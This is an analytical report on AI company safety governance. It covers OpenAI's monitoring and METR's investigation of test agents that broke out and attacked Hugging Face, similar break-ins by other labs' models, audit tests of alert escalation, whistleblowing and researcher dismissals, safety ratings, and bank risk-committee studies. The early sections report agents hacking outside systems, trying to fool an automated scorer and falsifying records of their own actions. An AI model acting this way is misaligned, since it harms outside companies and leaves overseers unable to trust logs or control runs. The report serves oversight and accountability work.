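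OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That implies an alert by early July 10, so detection would have taken roughly two days instead of 11. The estimate is plausible because the agents described their plans plainly.

OpenAI's estimate still deserves some caution. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its review, and if the current system includes those improvements, it was tested on an incident that had helped shape it. A future model might also reveal less in its reasoning. Finally, a page alerts staff but does not itself stop a run. Staff received an alert on June 27 and let the run continue, so the estimate depends on both the monitor and the pause rule working.

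### What METR found

OpenAI invited METR to investigate with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message. At that speed, the activity may be many times larger by the time a warning arrives the next morning.

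The investigators also revised the explanation of why the agents broke in. OpenAI had first reported that they did it to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This affects the remedy, because a company worried about stolen answers might just hide them better, which would do little to discourage agents trying to pass an impossible test. OpenAI is now training models to report broken tasks or stop safely.

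Agents also researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. Even so, a response team should keep a copy of the logs where agents cannot reach it, because an investigation based on falsified records could clear the wrong agent or miss a victim.

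METR did not check OpenAI's account of its own organisation. It concentrated on July 7 to July 13, so the May sighting was outside its scope. It also did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who knew about the board and when. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted.

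METR also acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators in had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether a developer's remedies address the root causes. These could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner from a narrower inquiry.

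Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt the company gave the agents. Anthropic believes misleading instructions may have contributed to its own July incidents, so the wording of OpenAI's prompt could matter too.

### What the Safety and Security Committee did

It is unclear whether anyone warned the SSC before OpenAI made the link on July 20. The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board, so a briefing from them would have left out the most important fact.

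The committee's later role is somewhat clearer. On July 21 OpenAI wrote that it was regularly briefing the SSC on its new security controls and their impact, including slower research. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI then promised to take the completed review to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. By late August it reported that its investigation and remedies had gone through its safety governance processes.

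None of these statements attributes a decision to the committee. It may have insisted on the long pauses in research or approved what managers had already chosen. None of the four changes OpenAI announced in August sets a severity level at which the SSC must be told about an incident.

### Incidents at other companies and in Australia

OpenAI took much longer to notify the Australian government. In June 2026 one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). IBTimes UK reported that California's complaint also cites the case, alleging that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident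 "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation and reports no attempt at concealment in these cases.

Meta confirmed a similar break-in during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). So did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). KPBS reports that Anthropic and Meta found their cases themselves, and Axios notes that both announced them in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests that the attack may have prompted them to look for such cases.

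| Case | What the company has acknowledged or others have reported | When the victim or the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents left an internal test and attacked a company | OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the first breach |
| OpenAI and Medicare | An agent breached a government data portal in June | The government learned in September |
| Anthropic, four cases | A mistake connected hacking tests to the internet | Public disclosures from July 30 to September 9 |
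| Meta and Google | Models entered real companies' systems during tests | Public reports in August and September |

In the two OpenAI cases, the time from intrusion to notification was nine days for Hugging Face and between two and four months for Medicare. But OpenAI had help in the Hugging Face case in July, because Hugging Face had already announced an attack that OpenAI could match with its own evidence. The Medicare dates also don't separate the time OpenAI took to notice the breach from the time it then took to report it. Better monitoring would help a company notice a breach sooner, and a fixed deadline for warning victims would shorten the wait between noticing and reporting.

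The causes can also be compared, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents got past barriers, while Anthropic's models had an unintended open connection. Checking the connection before each test would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which were actively looking for a way out.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident totals are not comparable. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 counts losses of control during testing, not all of which were break-ins, while Anthropic's four were all intrusions into real outside systems. A company will also find more incidents if it searches its old logs thoroughly, so a low total may only mean that the company hasn't looked carefully.

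## Checking the arrangement from inside and outside

Most of the evidence about risk committees and security teams comes from the companies that run them, so someone has to check it. Internal auditors can read a company's logs and question its staff. Employees know about problems that were never logged. Outside raters can compare companies, but they mostly have to rely on what the companies publish.

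### Testing one control

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors ask both whether a control is well designed and whether it operates as designed. A sensible rule that staff ignore fails the second test.

Suppose a company copies OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts: 30 minutes to reach someone who can stop the run, and another 30 to clear the alert or pause. An auditor could test the rule like this:

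1. Read the procedure and find out who may stop a run at each hour of the week. If the answer is unclear, the control is badly designed.
2. Take the list of alerts directly from the monitoring system. A list from the team that handles alerts may leave out the ones nobody handled.
3. For each alert, compare the times at which it fired, reached someone and led to a decision. Check that the person on duty had the technical permissions to stop the run.
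4. Give a specialist a sample of alerts that staff classed as minor, and have the specialist classify them again without seeing the first result.
5. Start from known trouble, such as a crashed service or a complaint from another company, and find out whether any alert fired.
6. Send a harmless test alert at three o'clock on a Sunday morning.

A small sample can miss lost alerts. If a system loses one alert in 20, an auditor who checks 60 alerts still has about a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). A company with 1,000 serious alerts a year could therefore lose about 50 of them and still pass the check. Because a single lost alert could mean a break-in at another company, the auditor should check all the serious ones, and software can do most of the comparing.

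OpenAI would have had mixed results on these checks in the summer of 2026. The June 27 alert reached on-call staff, who advised that the test could continue, so an auditor who checked only whether the alert was delivered would have been satisfied. Step 1 would probably have revealed more, since OpenAI announced in August that it still had to clarify who may pause an activity. The late May sighting came from a team's own observations, and only step 5 would have had much chance of finding it.

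Gomez and colleagues give an example of what such an audit might find. Investigators could not work out what had happened in an incident because routine deletion had removed too much of each conversation from the company's logs. They propose keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. A company that discovers this gap during a real incident cannot recover the deleted data.

### The case for internal audit, and the shortage of auditors

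In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that directors need a source of information besides the executives. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust that assessment.

The people who build a model often help to evaluate it, and they may reach conclusions that suit them. Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. Auditors could also receive warnings from employees who don't trust their managers. An internal auditor can hear confidential details that an employee might not be free to share with an outsider.

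Schuett acknowledges several drawbacks. Audits take up busy researchers' time and could delay a release by weeks or months if they uncover a bad test. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. And few people know both auditing and AI.

The shortage of expertise matters more for some audits than for others. An auditor needs to understand a model to check whether a hacking test brought out its full ability, and the answer may be out of date within months. Most of the alert test requires only timestamps, permission lists and interviews, which ordinary IT auditors already know how to use. Only the reclassification in step 4 clearly needs a specialist. A company could therefore start auditing its escalation and access controls now, while it trains or hires people for the harder work. It would still need that harder work, because an auditor who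 reads only minutes and organisation charts may approve a well-run committee that is receiving bad test results.

### Whom to hire and what to show them

| Who does the audits | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | They know the systems, and secrets stay inside | Outsiders may not trust the results |
| Employees with outside specialists | Outsiders add skills and credibility | The two groups have to agree on who sees and does what |
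| An outside firm | It can start quickly and knows how to audit | It needs access to secrets and may want to sell the company other services |

Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who can bring in specialists. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British online bank, for example, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. An AI company that recruits auditors from its safety team should not let them audit controls they recently helped to design.

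The hardest trade-off is how much secret information to show auditors. An auditor who sees only policies can judge only what the company intends. Incident records and interviews show what staff did, and some audits also require system logs or access to the model. Each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. Companies can reduce that risk by having auditors work in a closed environment from which they cannot copy anything, or by limiting the length of their access and the number of queries. OpenAI set both limits when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined the private reasoning of two of its models. If a company refuses access that an audit needs, the auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance.

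Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. But Anthropic's employees are not supposed to share model architectures (the models' internal designs) because the company considers the risk of a leak too high. An auditor could test how alerts are handled without knowing the architecture. It would be harder to judge whether monitors can still follow the next model's reasoning, since that depends partly on the model's design.

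Timing is also a problem. Companies normally audit their highest-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, or roughly three times between annual audits. They suggest faster reviews of six to eight weeks after an incident. Even those would have been too slow for OpenAI's decision to resume hacking tests on July 7, two days after it opened an incident. An audit can establish whether a company follows its restart rule, but someone other than the auditor has to apply the rule when the company decides whether to restart.

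### How staff warnings are supposed to work

An employee with a concern needs somewhere to report it, an investigator who does not work for the person accused, and protection from punishment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic 90% for its commitments in this area, which only G42 clearly matched. Anthropic's staff can anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible breaches of the safety policy. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in a way that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly.

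Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, found that the better policies offer several ways to report a concern, some of them anonymous. The policies are much weaker on what happens after a report, and even the leading companies scored at or near zero on parts of that process, such as standards for investigations and checks on whether the system works. An employee may therefore know where to report a concern but have little idea how the company will decide whether it is justified.

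Reviewers for the index also judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not treat whistleblowers in line with their own policies. They criticized Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. California's SB 53 now forbids retaliation against some employees, but employees still have to risk their jobs before they find out how well the law works.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

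Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. About a week earlier, its security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times reported that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The security staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with this researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

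The three describe different explanations for their dismissal:

| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason the researcher reports being given |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | The way he communicated with METR |
| Balesni | Helped to investigate the break-in, and worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations |
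| Wang | Worked on safety and promoted "pacing", or slowing development so that safety work can catch up | Opening an executive's email |

Korbak said that he had received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes Wang as saying that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed her access when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

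On October 9, OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, according to the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

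The researchers had been warning colleagues that new model designs could make AI reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak believes this is why OpenAI fired him. In a joint letter, the three denied being the source of a news story about those designs. They also wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (top executives), as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

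Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule and OpenAI enforced it more strictly because of their views. Someone with access to the files could test that by checking when the investigation began, who asked for it, whether the rule was in writing at the time, and what happened to other employees who had broken it.

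The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would be an obvious body to do this. Directors could hear the confidential evidence and publish only their conclusion, which would protect the company's secrets and the privacy of everyone involved. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the three addressed their letter to the committee. But the October 9 reply came from OpenAI's research leaders and did not mention a review by the committee.

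As with Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, the firings may discourage employees from giving warnings even if OpenAI's account is correct. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have every reason to deny it, so the remaining employees cannot learn much from a denial. They also don't know exactly what the three did wrong, which makes it hard to avoid doing the same. The rule on contact with outside evaluators needs to be especially clear, because investigators such as METR depend on employees being willing to answer their questions.

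The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case as a pretext to pull back from METR, but that does not seem to have happened so far. OpenAI has described a pilot in which staff from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company, although METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

### What resignations can and cannot show

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to Coxon's decision to resign. The models in that case were OpenAI's, which makes the resignation weaker evidence about Anthropic's own committees.

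David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). His opinion deserves some weight because he was in a good position to know how test results became public statements. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The two statements could both be true, but neither is specific enough to check.

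Jan Leike made a more useful complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). An auditor could compare the computing time OpenAI had promised the team with what it received. Altman and Brockman responded that the company needed to keep improving its safety work, even if this delayed releases, but they did not address the complaint about compute.

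Resignations cannot show how common a problem is. Satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying, and unhappy ones may keep quiet because of their shares or their colleagues. People also leave over the whole direction of the industry, which no risk committee could fix. Learning about governance from a departure requires knowing whether the person raised the concern internally, who heard it and what they did about it. A company could have its internal auditors, rather than the person's former manager, ask these questions in an exit interview.

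On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). An exodus would put pressure on the companies, which compete hard for skilled researchers, but it would also remove the people most likely to notice and report a danger. The concerns that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly came from OpenAI's own researchers. If such people left, the SSC and outside investigators would have fewer insiders willing to tell them what the official reports leave out.

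### Rating companies from their documents

Stelling and colleagues rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. Anthropic scored highest with 49%, followed by G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Google DeepMind scored 12%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 75%, so most of what is missing already exists in another company's framework.

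Only G42 had a formal risk committee of managers. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which may partly explain why it fits the criteria so well. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA, received no credit for internal audit because their frameworks give auditors no role in checking AI risk. These companies may still have internal auditors, as is standard at listed companies.

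A July 2025 score sheet from the Future of Life Institute uses very similar criteria and shows how a score comes about. Anthropic's result for decision-making is the plain average of four items:

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for every key risk | 25% | 10% |
| A risk committee of managers that meets regularly | 0% | 0% |
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 50% |
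| Procedures for escalating incidents | 75% | 50% |
| **Average** | **44%** | **28%** |

Decision-making counts for 25% of the governance score. Advice and challenge, audit, and oversight count for 20% each, culture for 10% and transparency for 5%. Anthropic's governance score is therefore 0.25 × 44 + 0.20 × 35 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.10 × 63 + 0.05 × 72, or about 48%.

OpenAI scores zero for having a risk committee, despite the role of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The same sheet gives OpenAI 90% for having a committee that advises management. The raters probably counted the SAG as an adviser because OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. Stelling and colleagues scored both items the same way.

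This is a defensible reading of OpenAI's framework, but it has a large effect on the score. If the raters had also given the SAG 90% as a risk committee, OpenAI's average for decision-making would have risen from 28% to 50%, and its governance score from 38% to about 44%. That would have closed more than half of the gap with Anthropic without OpenAI changing anything. A company could also raise its score by renaming an advisory group and promising regular meetings, whether or not anyone listened to the group.

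Scores based on documents can also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic only 25% for oversight by a board committee because its 2025 framework did not name one, but Anthropic disclosed its safety and risk committee in its 2026 share filing. A company may also do less than its documents suggest. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led readers to expect.

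Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they rated what companies had committed to, and could not tell whether a process was well designed or whether staff followed it. A careful company that publishes little may therefore score below a careless one with a detailed framework.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For the institute's Summer 2026 index, which covers more than safety frameworks, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first overall with 2.66 out of 4.3, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Three of the four indicators behind the governance and accountability grade concern whistleblowing. Risk committees count towards a separate grade for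 safety frameworks.

The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate a result as they can with the 2025 score sheet. The results also depend on who the experts are, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several are prominent for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

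The index's specific recommendations are easier to judge than its grades. It calls on OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the SAG and on Google DeepMind to establish which body can stop a release without executives' agreement. Readers can check both points against the companies' published rules.

### Comparing the ratings with later incidents

The index's evidence closed on June 3, 2026, shortly before a series of incidents became public. That makes a rough comparison possible:

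| Company | Governance score, 2025 study | Governance grade, Summer 2026 | Break-ins by its models that became public after June 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | Four, during hacking tests |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | Hugging Face and Medicare, among others |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- | Three companies, during tests |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | One company, during a test |

The four companies in the table are the highest-rated in the index, and all of them had a model break into someone else's systems. They build some of the most capable models and test those models' hacking skills more than most, while companies with lower grades may not have searched their logs as carefully. The table therefore doesn't show that good governance causes break-ins or that the ratings are worthless.

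A fair comparison would fix the ratings first and then count incidents per risky test at each company, but companies do not routinely publish how many such tests they run. Stelling and colleagues' criteria include escalation procedures, so one could at least test whether companies that score better on that item notify victims sooner.

The index did identify one relevant weakness in advance. It criticised OpenAI because outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, and recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of such use earlier. A few weeks later, agents in an internal test attacked Hugging Face. The test was a different activity from internal use, but it had the same gap in outside scrutiny. The reviewers could not have known that an OpenAI team had seen agents on the internet without permission about a week before the review's evidence cutoff, because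 the company disclosed this only after the break-in. An internal auditor with access to the team's records could have found it in June.

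## Evidence from banks and from companies hit by data breaches

The AI industry has too few companies to show statistically whether risk committees prevent incidents. Suppose six of the twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks had a board committee for safety, and serious incidents then hit one of those six and three of the other six. With so few companies, that threefold difference could easily be due to chance.

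*Fisher's exact test* calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least that unusual. If committees made no difference, the four companies with incidents would be a random draw from the twelve. There are 495 ways to draw four companies from twelve:

| Incidents without a committee | Incidents with a committee | Ways to draw them | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 15 | 3.0% |
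| 3 | 1 | 120 | 24.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 225 | 45.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 120 | 24.2% |
| 0 | 4 | 15 | 3.0% |

Every split of the four incidents except two and two is at least as unusual as three and one, so the p-value is 270/495, or about 0.55. Researchers usually call a result significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. Even if all four incidents had hit companies without a committee, the p-value would be 30/495, or about 0.06. A study would need roughly 35 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 17%.

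Banks are a better subject for study than AI companies because there are many banks and they have published their results for decades. Studies of data breaches can also draw on a large number of companies.

### Two traps in the data

Comparing companies that have risk committees with those that don't can mislead because companies choose whether to set them up, a problem known as *selection*. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that US banks with less capital and larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk management. A simple comparison could therefore make risk management look harmful, because banks that took more risks had more reason to invest in it. It could also make risk management look more effective than it is, because a cautious board may both avoid risks and appoint a powerful risk officer.

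The *detection* trap arises when researchers count only the incidents that companies find. For example, if a company with good monitoring suffers 10 intrusions and finds 8, while a company with poor monitoring suffers 15 and finds 5, the first company reports more intrusions although it is safer. This is a serious problem for studies of data breaches, but less so for studies of banks, because unpaid loans and falling share prices eventually become visible whether or not a bank has a risk committee.

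### Powerful risk officers and the financial crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 large listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the six items in the score concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent member of the board committee in charge of risk had worked in finance, and whether that committee met more often than the average one.

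The main outcome was *tail risk*, which is how far a bank's shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, a rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk the following year. For an average bank, that means an average fall of about 4.1% on those days instead of 4.7%. When they compared different banks with one another, the difference was only 5.4%.

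Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher went with 10.6% lower tail risk, and these banks also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. It is unclear how their risk officers helped. They may have kept the banks away from risky mortgage securities. The first estimate supported this, but the effect was no longer significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

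Comparing the same bank at different times solves part of the selection problem, because it removes permanent differences between banks, such as a conservative culture. It does not account for changes in a bank's attitude to risk. After a scare, a bank may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

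The banks that had the highest tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks in the following decade, and they did not strengthen it any faster. An AI company may respond better to a bad incident, but the experience of banks is a reason not to assume that it will.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whom the chief risk officer reports to. It had basic data on 372 US banks, but details of reporting lines for only 85. The risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of these 85 banks and to the chief executive at six. The rest had some other arrangement or no such officer.

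The 85 banks' shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, Aebi and colleagues estimated that returns were 24 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported to the board and 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. These differences are very large, but they depend on 13 banks, so a few unusual cases could strongly affect them.

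Aebi and colleagues measured governance in 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused the reporting lines. But they had no valid way to correct for hidden differences between the banks. For example, a board that requires its risk officer to report to it directly is probably attentive in other ways too.

Having a risk committee did not help by itself. In one estimate, having a committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, while each meeting it held during the year was associated with returns 4.8 points higher. A committee would therefore have to meet about 6.4 times a year (0.307/0.048) to offset the lower returns, and the average committee met only four times. The extra meetings may not have caused the higher returns, since boards that already worry about risk tend to meet more often.

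Across the full sample, banks had worse crisis returns if more of their directors had a background in finance, and there was weaker evidence of the same pattern for independent directors, although both kinds of director are popular remedies. Aebi and colleagues suggest that before the crisis, boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked. A director can be independent of managers and still want what investors want. This supports the rule that OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' interests when they decide on safety, though the rule only helps if they follow it.

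### Committees that the law required

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up risk committees. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. Banks had until 2015 to comply. Researchers can use the law as a *natural experiment*, because some banks had to set up a committee they had not chosen to have.

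Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They mainly compared 14 banks that had to set up a risk committee with 38 that already had one. They used share price volatility to measure the change in risk in each group, then subtracted one change from the other. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the financial crisis.

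Risk fell in both groups, and slightly more at the banks that already had committees, but the difference was not statistically significant. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold, and again found no effect.

The design reduces but does not eliminate the selection problem. The banks that already had committees had become riskier during the crisis than the others, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 did not change the main conclusion. A sample of 14 banks may also be too small to detect a modest benefit. The evidence on chief risk officers is weaker still, because only four banks had to appoint one. Relative to the comparison group, risk at those four rose by about 23% of the typical level.

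The same researchers later extended the data to 2018 and reported the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). They ran 120 versions of the analysis, using several measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction, so the 3% is not evidence of a benefit. The 14% is not strong evidence of harm either, because the versions overlap and reuse the same few banks.

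Balasubramanyan and colleagues offer two explanations. Banks may have complied on paper and given the new committee or officer no power. Or closer monitoring may have led some banks to take fewer risks, while others took more because they now felt confident about managing them. They cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer between 1995 and 2010. Pernell and colleagues attribute this to *moral licensing*, the tendency to feel freer to take risks after doing something responsible. An AI company could make the same mistake if it ran more dangerous tests because it trusted its new monitors.

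Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that risk did not fall at banks the law required to have a risk committee, but banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially if the members had relevant expertise.

The banks with voluntary committees had lower tail risk but more volatile share prices overall. The result for expertise is clearer. Raising the share of experts on a voluntary committee from none to half was associated with a reduction in bad loans of 0.25% of assets, compared with an average of about 0.5%, though a business degree could be enough to count as an expert. Large banks that had a committee in 2006 had no less risk in the financial crisis than those without one.

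These results could mean that a committee works only if the directors want it, or that careful boards set up committees and would have done well without them. Stulz and colleagues compared banks before and after each bank set one up. This removes the effect of fixed differences between banks, but a board may set up a committee just when it becomes more careful.

The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees. The chairs described active monitoring and regular direct contact with the chief risk officer, and rarely reported disagreements with management over risk policy. They were describing their own committees, as Kolter was when he testified about OpenAI's. They also said regulatory matters took up about half their meeting time, which left less for new risks. Lawmakers who want AI companies to have effective committees should be careful about how many documents they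 require those committees to review.

A bank with both a risk committee and a chief risk officer can still suffer large losses. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan Chase had both when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012.

### Companies hit by data breaches

Studies of data breaches are closer to the work of a security team, but their results are harder to interpret. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) examined breaches that companies reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a board-level technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one.

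The association came mainly from young committees and from attacks by outsiders, and it weakened as committees became more established. It does not show that technology committees weaken security. A company that has been attacked, or expects to be, may set up a committee in response. A new committee may also order searches that uncover intrusions nobody had noticed. Higgs and colleagues favour a third explanation, that committees become better at preventing breaches with experience. Splitting the committees by age was a sensible way to test the first explanation, but all three predict the same pattern. Because the study counts reported breaches, it cannot separate better detection from worse security.

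Higgs and colleagues also found that share prices fell less after an outside attack if the company had a technology committee. The committee apparently reassured investors, but the share price reaction is not evidence of how secure the company was.

There is some direct evidence that companies change their governance after breaches. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, companies that had experienced a breach were more likely to give their audit committee written duties for overseeing information technology. Similarly, in a dataset of 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches, companies whose directors had a background in technology or cybersecurity tended to have more breaches. These companies may well have recruited such directors because they were worried about attacks.

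The time a company takes to notice a breach is a more useful measure than the number of breaches it reports, because it counts faster detection in the company's favour. Xu, Liu and Li (2023), in *Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, found that companies with a technology committee identified breaches more quickly than those without one. They left to future work the question of whether companies with committees differ in other ways, so the committee may not be the cause.

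Average detection time excludes breaches that nobody finds, so it can make a company that finds more breaches look worse. If one company finds only obvious breaches, each within a week, and another also finds a hidden one after 300 days, the second has the longer average.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a chief information security officer. The closest comparison is a bank's chief risk officer, who also has to warn colleagues about dangers in profitable work. But a risk officer mostly examines risks the bank has chosen to take, while a security officer also faces attackers who adapt to each new defence.

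### What carries over to AI companies

The finding about authority probably carries over best to AI companies. Banks were safer when the risk officer had high rank and pay, and this evidence is more convincing than a simple correlation because it compares each bank with itself over time. An AI company could apply the finding by making its head of security or its Responsible Scaling Officer a senior executive.

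The argument for a direct reporting line to the board also applies to AI companies, because a chief executive who wants to launch a model has much the same conflict of interest as one who wants to expand lending. The estimated size of the effect does not carry over, though, because it comes from 13 banks in a single crisis. A direct line takes only a few hours of directors' time, so a company does not need precise evidence of the benefit to justify it.

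The evidence on resources is thinner, because none of these studies measured the size of a committee's staff or budget. The findings on meetings, expertise and time spent on regulation suggest that committees need time and knowledge, but do not show how much of either they need.

Banks also operate under conditions that AI companies do not share:

| | Banks | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Measured losses | Bad loans and daily share prices | Few known incidents, with no common unit of harm |
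| Capital rules | Must hold capital to absorb losses | No comparable financial cushion for harm by models |
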